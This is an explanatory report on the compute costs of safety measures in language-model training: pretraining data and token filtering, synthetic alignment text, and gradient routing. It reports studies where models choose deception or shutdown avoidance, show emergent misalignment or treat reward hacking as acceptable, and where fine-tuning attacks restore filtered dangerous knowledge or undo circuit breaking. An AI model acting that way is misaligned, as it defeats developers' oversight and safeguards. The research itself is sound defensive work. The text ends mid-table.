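# Safety and Computational Efficiency in the Training of Large Language Models

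## What safety and compute mean in the training of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it. Developers train the network by running text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output, so that its predictions improve. The total amount of arithmetic in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the run's compute, and it accounts for much of the cost of making a model.

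Measures that make a model safer use compute. A developer may run a classifier over the training text to screen out dangerous material, train a second model to score answers for harm, or generate attacks and train the model on them. Methods that save compute also change the resulting model, sometimes for the worse and sometimes for the better. Whether safety and efficiency conflict depends on the stage of training and the kind of safety.

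### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the objective as maximising the likelihood of the text. The model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason this way. The objective favours probable text whether or not it is true or harmless, so a model can also learn instructions for making a toxin if its data contain them. Recent projects divide pretraining into further stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then on a 100-billion-token mix rich in mathematics and code (midtraining), and then on another 100 billion tokens that included many long documents.

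Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but uses far less data, consisting of prompts paired with the kind of answers the developer wants. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model, now called the policy, writes its own answers. Each answer receives a score, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model, which learns from people's rankings of answers, or from another AI system used in place of people. For mathematics and code, a program can check the result. Supervised fine-tuning and RL together make up most of post-training.

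Developers can work on safety at any stage of training. Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering of their pretraining data for safety. Developers can also add text to the data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds alignment passages that make up about 0.55 percent of the pretraining data. During supervised fine-tuning, developers include harmful requests answered with refusals, and during RL they give harmful answers lower scores.

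Supervised fine-tuning and RL on human preferences do not automatically make a model safe. OpenAI used both to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The training prioritized helpfulness to the user and did not teach the model to refuse. When a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

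### Estimating compute

Two rules of thumb cover most of the arithmetic. For a model with P parameters and T tokens of text:

- training compute ≈ 6 × P × T
- forward-pass compute ≈ 2 × P × T

A forward pass runs text through the model without any learning. It takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a change in each parameter would alter the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 operations, which brings the total to 6. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses this 6PT rule to put midtraining and RL on a common budget.

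Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. A single forward pass over the same tokens takes 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a third as much. Screening the whole corpus with a model of equal size would therefore add a third to the training compute, while using a classifier a hundredth of the size would add about 0.3 percent.

In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so P counts only the active ones. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. With 33 trillion training tokens, the rule gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count would inflate this estimate more than thirtyfold. The rule also leaves out most of the computation for attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another. That computation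 grows with the length of the text, so the rule underestimates the compute needed to train on long documents.

Estimating the compute for RL requires both formulas. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides this compute into generating answers, updating the policy and scoring. For each token of an answer, generation takes about 2P operations and the update about 6P. Many RL methods also compare the policy with a frozen copy, the reference model, to keep it from drifting too far, which adds another 2P. A reward model with R parameters adds 2R, so choosing a smaller one reduces the compute for scoring. OpenAI scored the answers of its 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, using about a thirtieth of the compute of a forward pass through the policy.

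Many projects publish GPU-hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours they ran, instead of FLOP. GPU-hours alone don't show how much arithmetic was done, because processors rarely run at full speed. Ettinger and colleagues reached about 41 percent of the theoretical peak when pretraining their 32-billion-parameter model. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives a figure well below 10 percent for post-training, where the model generates answers token by token and processors spend much of their time waiting. A GPU-hour of post-training therefore usually involves much less arithmetic than a GPU-hour of pretraining.

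### Four properties under one name

Researchers use the word "safe" for at least four properties, and they test each in a different way.

Refusal is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A fair test also counts the harmless requests that it declines by mistake.

Resistance to attack is a model's ability to keep refusing harmful requests when someone tries to make it comply. An attacker may reword a request until the model complies or, with access to the weights, fine-tune the model to stop refusing. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce a harmful answer.

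Absence of dangerous knowledge concerns what a model is able to do, regardless of whether it would refuse. Testers look for poor performance on the forget domain (the knowledge the developer wants the model to lack) and intact performance on the retain domain (the knowledge it should keep).

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating on a task, from what the observer can see. It matters most for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Preserving monitorability may require more compute or reduce capability, a tradeoff that researchers call the monitorability tax.

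A method can improve one aspect of safety and harm another. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing whole medical documents from the pretraining data reduced the model's medical ability. But when they then trained that model to refuse health questions, it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

They also tried RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of an unwanted subject. Before any attack, the RMU model predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did, so a test of knowledge alone would have ranked it as safer. But fine-tuning restored its medical ability to the normal level with one-thirteenth of the tokens that the most resistant filtered model needed.

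### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, which some papers call the safety tax, is the extra overhead of making an AI system aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers and users intend, compared with building an unaligned one. LessWrong, a discussion forum whose contributors include many AI safety researchers, counts developer time, compute and lost performance as parts of this overhead. Its entry says the tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum at which alignment makes the system useless.

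The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea of an alignment tax to Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits Paul Christiano with making it popular. The EA Forum entry on the term lists a 2017 page by Yudkowsky on added development time, a 2020 talk by Christiano, and *A general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment*, a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. Christiano distinguished persuading developers to accept the tax from finding methods that lower it. The 2022 InstructGPT paper used the term for a drop in scores on public benchmarks after RL, which is easy to measure. OpenAI reduced this drop by mixing pretraining data into the updates.

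Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, split the concept into parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay in circulation by January 2023:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability relative to an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

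Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had earlier drawn a similar division between performance, cost and date.

These taxes can differ widely within a single project. Leike guessed that InstructGPT's total development cost was roughly 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's, several times the percentage for compute. He added that most of this cost does not grow with model size. The work took about nine months the first time and three once the team had data and code to reuse.

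How large a tax a developer can accept depends on the setting. Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can switch easily. He thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax might be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research and do not compete in a market.

Leike also proposed expressing lost performance as compute. If an aligned model needs T percent more compute at inference (when in use) to match the unaligned one, the tax is T percent. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 percent. He puts the tax at 40 percent for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, though counting only the three extra answers gives 30 percent.

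### Lost ability and added cost in one unit

A similar conversion works for training compute, using the loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token and falls as training goes on. The compute ratio is the fraction of its training that a baseline model needs to reach the same loss as the model under test. The compute slowdown is the inverse of this ratio.

Suppose a baseline has this loss curve, invented for illustration and the same for both domains:

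| Share of the baseline's training compute | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.00 |
| 10% | 3.20 |
| 100% | 2.56 |

A developer now trains a second model on filtered data with the same total compute. Its final loss on the forget domain is 4.00, which the baseline reached after 1 percent of its training, so the compute ratio is 0.01 and the slowdown is 100. Its final loss on the retain domain is 2.62, slightly worse than the baseline's. Interpolating between the rows on logarithmic axes shows that the baseline passed 2.62 after about 79 percent of its training, so the slowdown is about 1.27.

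If the filtered model improves with compute at the same rate as the baseline, that last figure means the developer needs about 27 percent more compute to recover the ability lost to filtering on the retain domain. If running the filter adds another 3 percent, the developer needs about 1.3 times the original compute to produce a model as capable as the baseline outside the forget domain.

For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford measured a compute slowdown on medical text of more than 7,000-fold when they filtered individual tokens and about 30-fold when they removed whole documents. In their experiments, the loss of filtered models fell more slowly with added compute, so the slowdown grew with scale, and each figure applies only to the model size at which it was measured. For the same reason, the slowdown understates how much more compute a filtered model would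 need to match an unfiltered one.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports the same quantity as a penalty, defined as one minus the compute ratio. For biology, its forget domain, the penalties are 95 and 96 percent for two strengths of data filtering and 99 percent for a method that confines the knowledge to removable parameters. These penalties correspond to slowdowns of 20, 25 and 100 times, differences that are hard to see in the percentages.

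Compute is a suitable unit for measuring knowledge and ability because loss tracks both reasonably well. It can also measure resistance to fine-tuning, as the amount of compute an attacker needs to overcome it. Refusal rates and monitorability cannot be expressed in compute, so a single compute figure for "safety" always leaves something out.

### How much compute post-training takes

The InstructGPT paper reports that training the 175-billion-parameter model took 60 petaflop/s-days for RL and 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The 6PT rule gives a similar pretraining figure of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, for 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. RL therefore used 1.6 percent as much compute as pretraining, and RL and supervised fine-tuning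 together used 1.8 percent.

Figures disclosed later vary by a factor of more than a hundred. The lowest comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the highest from *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages. In the table, pretraining includes midtraining and long-context training.

| Source | Pretraining | Post-training | Post-training relative to pretraining |
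|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 2,783,000 GPU-hours | 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.2% |
| *EngGPT2* | about 249,000 GPU-hours | about 4,000 GPU-hours | 1.6% |
| Ettinger and colleagues, first 32B reasoning model | about 47 days | about 9 days | 19% of wall-clock time |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | about 35,000 GPU-hours | about 18,000 GPU-hours | 51% |

Both ends of the range are misleading because they leave out training that the models relied on. DeepSeek-V3 gained reasoning ability through distillation, which means training on the outputs of other models, in this case the DeepSeek-R1 series. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, and the 5,000 hours do not cover the RL that produced R1. The developers of the Indian-language model continued pretraining an existing model, so their total excludes the original pretraining. Their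 RL run took only 763 GPU-hours, and nearly all the rest of post-training was supervised fine-tuning.

The Olmo figure also requires caution, because the nine days include trial runs at several learning rates, evaluations and time lost to cluster faults. The later extension of the best RL run gives a cleaner number. Ettinger and colleagues continued that run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. Their pretraining durations imply roughly 1.04 million GPU-hours, so the extension alone took about 11 percent as much. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also reports using more than 10 percent as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. For reasoning models, 10 percent is therefore a better guide than InstructGPT's 2 percent.

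RL's share of training compute may well keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares ways to split a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For a model of a given size, the best split shifts towards RL as the budget grows, at least when the model gets one attempt per problem. With sixteen attempts, more pretraining can still be the better use of compute.

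Most of this compute goes toward improving capability. Ettinger and colleagues chose their post-training data to improve mathematics, coding, instruction following and conversation, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* credits its larger compute budget with reasoning results comparable to GPT-5's. The post-training share is therefore an upper limit on the compute developers use for safety at this stage, and probably well above the actual amount. The share also determines how much a safety measure adds to overall compute when it makes post-training more compute-intensive. Doubling post-training compute would have added 0.2 percent to DeepSeek-V3's total training compute, while for DeepSeek-V3.2 it would add more than a tenth of the compute used in pretraining.

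## Filtering and adding pretraining data

Pretraining uses so much compute that even a safety measure that itself uses a lot of compute may increase the total only slightly. Developers' two main options at this stage are to remove text that teaches dangerous knowledge and to add text that shows the behaviour they want.

### How a filter works

A pretraining corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to dispose of most of them cheaply. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built one to keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons. It has four steps:

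1. A program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory methods. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus. About 92 percent pass at this point.
2. A classifier reads the remaining documents and gives each a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The classifier was ModernBERT-Large, a 395-million-parameter language model that the team fine-tuned on labelled papers and web pages.
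3. A threshold turns the score into a decision. The team set it at 0.0105, so a score of barely 1 percent was enough to reject a document.
4. The developer removes the rejected documents and fills the gap with other text, so that the model still trains on the same number of tokens.

### What the filter costs

A classifier only needs a forward pass. One with 50 million parameters that reads 1 trillion tokens uses 2 × (5 × 10^7) × 10^12 = 10^20 FLOP, or 0.24 percent of the 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP needed to train the 7-billion-parameter model in the background section. For a classifier with C parameters and a model with P parameters:

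compute overhead ≈ s × C / (3 × P)

Here s is the share of tokens that the classifier reads. If a keyword search clears 92 percent of the text first, s falls to 0.08 and the overhead drops from 0.24 to about 0.02 percent. For a classifier the size of ModernBERT-Large, the overhead drops from 1.9 to about 0.16 percent.

The real saving is somewhat smaller, because long documents are more likely to contain two of the listed terms. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 6.9 × 10^19 FLOP on the main corpus. That is about 18 percent of the compute needed to read all 500 billion tokens under the rule, although the search sent the classifier only 8.4 percent of the documents.

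The whole pipeline took 2.62 × 10^20 FLOP, which was 0.83 percent of training compute, or 0.61 percent when the team used the classifier only in the last phase of training. About two-thirds of the pipeline's compute went to a 70-billion-parameter model that labelled and generated examples for the classifier. The team's figure for training compute includes extra forward passes that save memory. Under the 6PT rule, which leaves these passes out, the overhead would be about 1.2 percent. Since labelling is done only once, this share should shrink for larger models.

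Measured in GPU time, the overhead of filtering is higher, at 18 percent. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training. The figure is presumably higher by this measure because the GPUs sat idle during the keyword search, which runs on CPUs.

### Precision, recall and the loss of useful text

A filter's recall is the share of unwanted documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of the documents it catches that are unwanted. Lowering the filter's threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier of O'Brien and colleagues removed 2 percent of the documents in the last phase of training, and with a threshold of 0.0105 it removed 5 percent.

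On a labelled test set that included web pages, the keyword search alone had a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 44 percent. Its precision on the real corpus was probably much lower, since over a third of the test documents were unwanted. If 1 percent of the corpus were unwanted (a hypothetical figure), a search that flags 8.4 percent of documents would have a precision of at most 12 percent, so at least 88 percent of the documents it removed would be harmless.

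To find out what this loss does to a model, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, which asks multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons. Guessing scores 25 percent, but picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test, so they made two stricter versions. One drops the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The other scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare them.

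| Filter | WMDP-Bio, stricter multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword search only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword search, with the classifier added in the last phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keyword search and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When each answer was scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They stayed above chance on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because some still contain clues to their answers. General ability hardly changed. Most of the apparent gain in the third row comes from a single benchmark, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, so the gain is weak evidence that filtering helps. The team also had plenty of other text to replace what they removed. A developer who already uses all the good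 text available would have to repeat documents or use worse ones.

### Teaching the knowledge back

Anyone with a model's weights can try to fine-tune the missing knowledge into it. O'Brien and colleagues did this with 305 million tokens of papers on the unwanted topics, over 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout and were more than ten times as resistant as models with the post-training safeguards they compared. The main safeguard was circuit breaking, which trains low-rank adapters to scramble the model's internal activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

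The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, roughly 0.2 percent of the GPU time used for training, so the compute required would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think the difficulty of getting good data might. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and real weapons knowledge would be harder to collect.

Measuring resistance by loss gives a much lower estimate. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on a corpus from which the most medical documents, making up 20 percent of the tokens, had been removed. Fine-tuning the largest model on 0.1 million tokens of medical papers lowered its loss on such papers to that of an unfiltered model. A model can reduce its loss quickly by learning a field's style and vocabulary, whereas WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of facts. The *DETER* models were also smaller and trained on far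 less text. Still, the gap between 0.1 million and 305 million tokens means that a claim of resistance is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

Glarou and Jaggi also used the most medical of the removed documents in training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on these documents, which changes the parameters to increase the loss on them. If the batches are the ordinary size, this adds about 2 percent to training compute. This increased the fine-tuning needed to match the unfiltered model threefold at 113 million parameters and about twentyfold at 1 billion. The loss on general text barely changed, but the largest model did somewhat worse on biology questions than one trained with filtering alone.

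Filtering offers little protection when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt, as it might be if the model had a search tool. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

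### Filtering individual tokens

Filters that keep or remove whole documents may discard a long article because of one paragraph, or keep a dangerous paragraph because the rest of the page is harmless. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show real dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in and biology as a closely related subject that the models should keep.

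The experiments compared two methods of filtering medical tokens, loss masking and token removal. In loss masking, the model reads a medical token as part of the context, but training ignores its prediction of that token. Token removal also ignores the prediction, and replaces the token with a placeholder so the model never sees it. Masking leaves the sentence intact, which helps the model learn the surrounding words, but the model may still learn something about medical terms from reading them. Neither method saves compute, because the filtered tokens or their placeholders still take up space in the sequence.

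Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with 3 to 50 percent of tokens filtered. When both methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, token filtering reduced biology knowledge less than document filtering did. Both methods became more effective as models grew, up to the slowdowns given earlier for the largest model, which were 7,000-fold for token filtering and 30-fold for document filtering.

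The 7,000 figure is probably less precise than it looks. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of model size, so compute differs by a factor of only about 870 between the smallest and largest models. Estimating a larger slowdown seems to require extrapolating the baseline's loss curve below its smallest finished model. Other tests still support the general result. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on other subjects.

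Two studies found token filtering harder to reverse than document filtering, but how much harder remains uncertain. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford needed about nine times as much fine-tuning to restore medical ability after token removal as after document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi compared the same two methods and found a factor of 1.3 to 2.2, with the largest value at 1 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford's larger model sizes may account for part of the difference.

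Token filtering also needs a more complex classifier, because the words on both sides of "virus" determine whether it is a medical or a computing term. Rathi and Radford combined a language model that reads left to right with one that reads right to left. Each appears to have 224 million parameters in the final version. By the overhead formula, running both over every token adds about 8 percent to the training compute of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, but only 0.2 percent to that of a 70-billion-parameter model.

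The classifier also needs examples with a label for each token. To produce them, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret. They selected 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. The resulting classifier scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. ModernBERT-Large, a general-purpose model, scored 0.81.

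When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small increase in label errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it removes more useful text, and the model then needs more compute to recover. A developer can also handle label errors by routing gradients to separate parameters during training. Coarse labels did less harm than random errors. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well as those trained on token labels.

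### Adding text about well-behaved AI

O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite papers on the unwanted topics with false information, and mixed these versions into the last phase of training. This did not improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio. They suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

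Adding text has been more successful at changing how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn how an AI should act from what people write about AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model also received 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts as its developers would want. This text included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative.

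The team measured misalignment with 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which serves the AI's own ends, for example through deception or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic text included about 2,800 documents on similar situations for each of 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the team wrote no documents for them.

Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action on 45 percent of the questions that had matching documents, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with the synthetic text. The textbook questions are the better test because the training data didn't include thousands of near-answers to them. On those questions, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. Removing most discussion of AI from the corpus helped less, lowering the rate to 31 percent on the questions with matching documents and 22 percent on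 the textbook questions.

All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time on questions with matching documents. The model trained with synthetic text did so 9 percent of the time.

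Tice and colleagues also tried adding 500 million tokens of the synthetic text later in training, either during midtraining only or in a separate final stage along with an equal amount of ordinary text. After post-training, the final-stage model had a misalignment rate of 15.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent when the synthetic text appeared throughout. The seven capability benchmarks included MMLU, which tests factual knowledge, and PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects.

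| Where the synthetic text appeared | MMLU | PIQA | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 53% | 66% | 49% |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 51% | 55% | 45% |
| Midtraining only | 47% | 58% | 47% |
| Separate final stage | 47% | 63% | 47% |

Tice and colleagues describe this alignment tax as minimal. The average drop of 2 to 4 points is modest, but the drops of 11 points on PIQA and 6 on MMLU are not trivial. With one training run per model, it is hard to tell how much of these drops is due to chance.

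Training on the synthetic text throughout adds 1 percent to compute, while the final stage adds about 0.2 percent. Writing the text may take more compute than training on it. The team wrote it with several models of different sizes, but if a 32-billion-parameter model had written all 5.5 billion tokens, it would have used about 1.5 percent as much compute as training. Developers can reuse the text for later models, and versions that add the text late in training need less than a tenth as much of it.

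### How well the added behaviour lasts

Tice and colleagues asked models to choose between two described actions, which is much simpler than carrying out a long task. Their post-training also included no RL and nothing that deliberately conflicted with the synthetic text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when there is a conflict. They trained models on documents about a fictional shipping charter, a set of rules for assigning crews to voyages. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest.

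When the two choices later differed, a model of about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The team then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, and repeated the fine-tuning. The rate dropped to 13 percent, even though the model had trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents. Across the models tested, the content of the fine-tuning examples mattered more than large changes in the number of documents. Using more compute to train on added text is therefore unlikely to compensate for flawed post-training data.

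The two versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation. Testing models by asking them what they would do could miss this kind of change.

Results from AI companies also differ. Baines and colleagues cite work at OpenAI in which the effects of such documents mostly disappeared after training for reasoning, and work at Anthropic in which the effects survived RL. Tice and colleagues found that added text gave no protection against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also reports no protection in a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 200 million tokens of synthetic documents. The documents presented reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) as compatible with good behaviour.

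### Whether filtering makes refusal harder to teach

One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know what harmful material looks like before it can learn to refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that support this, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. Both teams removed toxic and other harmful text from the pretraining data. After safety fine-tuning, these models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on such text. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that a model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI was less misaligned after post-training than the ordinary model.

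Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medical knowledge. After the refusal training described earlier, the model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Loss masking gave slightly fewer correct refusals than no filtering. Only the document-filtered model confused health questions with ordinary requests.

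O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on what the developer removes. Toxicity is a behavior that a model can learn from many sources and produce without special knowledge, so it helps for the model to have seen examples, whereas facts about a pathogen are precise and come from few documents. Rathi and Radford offer the compatible explanation that a model can learn to refuse a subject simply because the subject's vocabulary is unfamiliar. Their filtered models had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could probably teach such a model to refuse medicine as a whole but not one branch of it.

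This explanation doesn't fully account for the poor result with document filtering, which also removed medical knowledge. Perhaps enough medical language remained in the other documents to blur the boundary. The evidence on refusal after knowledge filtering is also limited to models with 1.8 billion parameters, because O'Brien and colleagues did not train their larger models to refuse.

The objection is therefore weaker for dangerous knowledge than for toxicity. A model that fails to refuse a question about a pathogen does less harm if it doesn't know the answer. Refusal still matters when the user supplies the information, so a filtered model needs a second safeguard for those cases, such as circuit breaking.

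## Confining dangerous knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering uses little compute, but each filtered training run produces only one version of a model. A laboratory that develops vaccines may need the same virology that a developer wants to keep from the general public. To serve both by filtering, the developer has to train two models from scratch, which doubles the compute. Four sensitive subjects can each be kept or filtered out, which gives 2^4 = 16 combinations, and each combination needs its own training run.

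Refusal training and request classifiers restrict access to sensitive knowledge with much less compute, but the knowledge stays in the model, where a successful attack can still extract it. A developer can instead train one model on all the data while directing the sensitive knowledge into a small group of parameters, then switch those parameters off for users who should not have that knowledge.

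### Gradient routing

The backward pass gives each parameter a gradient, which determines its update. Normally, every example can change every parameter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In most of the paper's applications, the mask consists of ones, which let a gradient through, and zeros, which block it. The forward pass stays the same, so the whole network still helps predict the text, but only the chosen part learns from it. If biology documents can update only one group of parameters, deleting that group after training should remove most of the model's knowledge of biology.

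*Selective modularity*, a research agenda that builds on this idea, presents gradient routing as an "economically-competitive" way to train safe systems, but the first version was far from competitive. In a later test on Wikipedia, a model trained with that version needed its full training budget to reach roughly the loss that a model trained on filtered data reached after 20 percent of training.

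The slowdown came from where Cloud and colleagues applied the mask. They blocked gradients at the network's activations, the values passed between layers. The backward pass runs from the output to the input, so blocking gradients at one point also distorts the gradients of parameters closer to the input. They also left some layers unmasked, so training on the unwanted text could update parameters that remained after the deletion.

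### Selective Gradient Masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues developed Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) to fix both problems. SGTM calculates all the gradients as usual and sets the unwanted ones to zero just before the update, so the others keep their correct values.

The developer first decides which parameters will be removable. A language model is a stack of blocks, each containing attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose units process each token separately. For their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in every block, about 2 percent of the block's parameters. Training then follows a different rule for each kind of text:

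| Training text | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Forget data (labelled as unwanted) | All parameters active | Removable parameters only |
| Retain data (confidently labelled as harmless) | Removable parameters set to zero | Permanent parameters only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain data | All parameters active | All parameters |

The rule for retain data trains the model to work without the removable parameters. After training, the developer permanently sets those parameters to zero.

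SGTM doesn't reduce the arithmetic in a training step, because it calculates gradients that it then discards. It takes more compute mainly because the model learns more slowly when its permanent parameters learn nothing from the forget data.

### Why mislabelled text tends to reach the removable parameters

A biology article that the classifier misses ends up in the unlabelled data, where it can update any parameter. Even so, most of what the model learns from it seems to go into the removable parameters, an effect Cloud and colleagues named absorption. By the time the model trains on the missed article, labelled examples have already trained the removable parameters to predict biology. These parameters respond strongly to the article, so they receive much of the update.

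Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, explain a similar method in a related way. Shared parameters receive conflicting updates from every subject, while reserved parameters receive few. The reserved parameters therefore learn a fact first, leaving little error for the shared parameters to correct.

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. In one run of their largest model, they left 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had therefore leaked into the permanent parameters, whereas all of it would have leaked with filtering.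 Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The gradients only partly support the explanation. Without masking, Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the removable parameters than English text did. But the permanent parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, which seems inconsistent with so little leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words, so leakage between biology and medicine could be higher.

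### Removing biology from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, which made up 3.7 percent of the tokens, were the forget domain. Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled the articles, so the data contained natural labelling errors, such as biology in articles on other subjects. The team treated 10 percent of the other articles as retain data and the rest as unlabelled.

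The study compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. All the models trained for the same number of steps. The table gives each model's compute penalty relative to a baseline model trained on all the data. A negative penalty means the model learned the subject better than the baseline.

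| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
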